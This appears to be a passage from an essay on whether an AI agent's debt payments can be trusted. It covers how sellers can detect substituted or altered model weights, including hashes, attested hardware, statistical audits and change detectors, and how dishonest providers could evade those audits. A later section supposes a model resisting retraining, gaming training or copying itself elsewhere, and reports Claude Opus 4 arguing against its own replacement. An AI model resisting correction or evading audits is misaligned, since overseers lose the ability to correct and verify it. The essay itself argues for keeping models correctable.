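The seller does not need to rule out all of this. Suppose the unaltered weights pay with a chance of 0.95 and altered ones with a chance of 0.2, and let *t* be the chance that someone alters or replaces them before the invoice falls due. The overall chance of payment is

0.95(1 − *t*) + 0.2*t* = 0.95 − 0.75*t*.

This is above one half when *t* is below 0.6. A seller whose goods cost 5 needs a chance of payment above 5/6, which requires *t* to be below about 0.16.

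| Chance of alteration | Chance of payment | Average gain if the goods cost 3 | Average gain if the goods cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 87.5% | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.80 | −0.20 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | −2.00 |
| 80% | 35% | −0.90 | −2.90 |

Two studies give some idea of how often models on commercial services change in normal operation. Chauvin and Le Merrer's group monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies offer particular models, for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so the chance of a change during a one-week delivery would be under 2%. The newer study by Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them, or 15%.

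Both rates are far below 0.6. The seller whose goods cost 5 could just tolerate even the higher one, and it overstates the danger, because these studies count any lasting change in a model's output, including changes caused by a new graphics chip or a software update. Most such changes presumably leave the model's treatment of debts roughly unchanged.

When alteration is deliberate, *t* depends on the buyer's own decision rather than on a background risk. If the buyer controls the weights, cares only about money and can tamper cheaply, the seller should expect *t* to be close to 1. The 0.6 threshold then serves as a limit on the share of dishonest buyers. A seller who believes that 30% of firms would alter their models, but cannot tell which, can still deliver to all of them and be paid 72.5% of the time.

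### What the seller can check

Publishing a hash is the simplest safeguard. A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change the string. Anyone with the file can confirm that it matches the developer's original. But the seller does not have the file the buyer is running, so a dishonest buyer can quote the published hash while running different weights. A mismatch also doesn't prove dishonesty, because a company may store the same weights with fewer digits to save memory.

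Attested hardware could tie the hash to the running system. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to stop the machine's operator from altering what runs inside it. The processor can sign a statement identifying the software and weights it has loaded. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, see this as a possible way to prove integrity, but it depends on particular hardware and on the provider's willingness to use it. In the purchase, the signed statement would also have to cover the system prompt and the payment software. It would have to come from the same run that decides on this invoice, because otherwise the buyer could keep an honest model in the protected area and use another for the payment.

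A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted chip. It lets a provider show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) report that such a proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is too slow for a busy chat service. That delay could be acceptable for a single payment decision on a large purchase, but the strongest models are much bigger, and proofs for them would presumably take longer.

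Without the provider's cooperation, the seller has to identify the model from the outside. Asking the model what it is does not help much. When Cai's group told three models in their system prompts that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models could be identified from their own answers much less often.

Statistical tests compare many answers instead. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect one sample of answers from the service and another from the genuine model, using the same prompts, and count how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers match less often across the two samples than within each sample, the service is probably running something different. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected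 fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even when that data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

Honest providers can also cause a mismatch, because they choose their own temperatures, hidden prompts and other settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method meant to allow for this. The method scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first fits a temperature that centres them. It then counts the answers that still stand out, which are more likely to come from another model.

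The company tested cases in which a cheaper model answers only one request in ten. With 200 requests and less than $0.16 in fees, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In the same comparison, the test by Gao and colleagues did not detect any substitutions once the company had adjusted it to tolerate honest variation, and neither did the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). These are the company's results for its own method, which clearly failed in one case, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. There, it never detected the 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

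Substituting so few requests hardly matters to the seller in the purchase. If one request in ten goes at random to a model that pays 20% of its debts, the chance of payment is still 87.5%. The seller should stop delivering only if random substitution reaches 60%, and at a rate of 25% the method detected 15 of the 16 combinations at least 73% of the time.

Selective substitution is much more dangerous. The rank-based paper warns that a dishonest provider could recognize an auditor's unusual queries and send those to the genuine model. A dishonest buyer could send only its invoices to another model, so every test on ordinary questions would miss the substitution. To catch this, the seller would have to run test queries that look like real invoices through the buyer's own system, which the buyer may not allow. Most of these methods also need the claimed model's weights for comparison, so outsiders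 can't use them to test models whose weights the developer keeps private.

Change detectors avoid that last problem by comparing a service with its own past. The 2025 method sends a single letter, "x", and records the probabilities that some services return for the most likely next tokens. It can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned those probabilities. The method is also worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

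The 2026 method needs only text. It finds prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied, and repeats them at a temperature near 0. Suppose a small change in the weights moves the odds between them from 1 to 1 to 1.02 to 1. The change would be hard to notice at a temperature of 1, but at 0.01 the odds become 1.02¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 7 to 1, and a few repetitions will usually reveal it.

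A detector of this kind can show that Monday's payment tests may be out of date and should be repeated, but not whether the model has become less honest. A more serious limit is that the seller can check on Monday and again on Wednesday morning, but detecting a change after the goods have left does not bring them back. From then on, detection protects the seller only if someone faces a penalty for the change.

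### Firm promises and the need for correction

A model could make its promises more reliable by resisting changes to its weights. It might argue against retraining, behave during training in ways that lead the developer to leave it unchanged, or try to copy itself elsewhere. A model that wanted its promises kept would have a reason to do this if it expected its replacement to break them.

Developers do not want models to resist retraining or replacement. Anthropic lists attempts to avoid shutdown among the safety risks of retiring models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered none, its aversion to shutdown led to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic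 asks the model not to undermine its developer's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, although it may object openly.

There is good reason for this position even if only paying debts matters, because resistance to retraining protects a model's mistakes as well as its promises. Suppose the model misreads one invoice layout as fraudulent, as in the earlier example, and so never pays the sellers who use it. Retraining could fix that, but a model that resisted retraining would keep leaving those sellers unpaid. It would also resist correction if someone had found a phrase that made it pay forged invoices.

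The weight holder can make the commitment instead. A firm could agree to keep the same model version and system prompt until its open invoices are settled, and put down a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. Altering the model saves the firm 4.5 on average for each debt of 6. If tests would catch the alteration with probability *d*, the deposit has to exceed 4.5/*d* to make altering the model unprofitable. At a detection rate of 69%, that is about 6.5 per debt, so the firm would tie up less money by placing the 6 with a third party who releases it on delivery. The deposit is smaller than the debt only when tests catch more than 75% of alterations.

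Someone who can hold the firm to such an agreement could often enforce the debt directly, so the weights would matter less. The arrangement is more useful when a developer makes the promise, because a developer has more reputation to lose than a single firm. The developer could announce how long it will serve each version, refuse tuning jobs that would make the model default on debts, and test each successor on valid receipts issued during its predecessor's service before switching.

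The seller loses nothing if a different model pays the 6, so the weights need not stay fixed permanently. A holder that promises to honour open debts, rather than to preserve the model that incurred them, can retrain the model as soon as it finds a fault, without leaving creditors unpaid. Creditors do have to trust the holder, and a model that runs on its own, outside any firm's control, may not have one.

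Sometimes the other party is the developer itself, as in Redwood Research's proposed deals with misaligned models. The developer does not have to worry that an outsider will alter the AI's disposition, but the AI has good reason to worry that the developer will. If the AI reveals its true aims in return for a promise, the developer can then train those aims away. Anthropic's pledge to keep old weights gives a model some assurance that its retirement can be reversed.

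It is unclear how much that assurance is worth to an AI. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the pledge, compares stored weights to a person's DNA. Someone who learned that a laboratory would keep their DNA and one day grow a happy person from it would not expect to survive as that person. An AI might likewise conclude that archived weights do nothing for the instance that made the deal. The essay still considers the pledge a good precedent for cooperation with AI systems, but argues that it needs exceptions. It quotes Olle Häggström, who imagines a deployed model that turns out to have extremely dangerous abilities, for example in building biological weapons. Keeping its weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because someone could steal them or the AI could smuggle them out.
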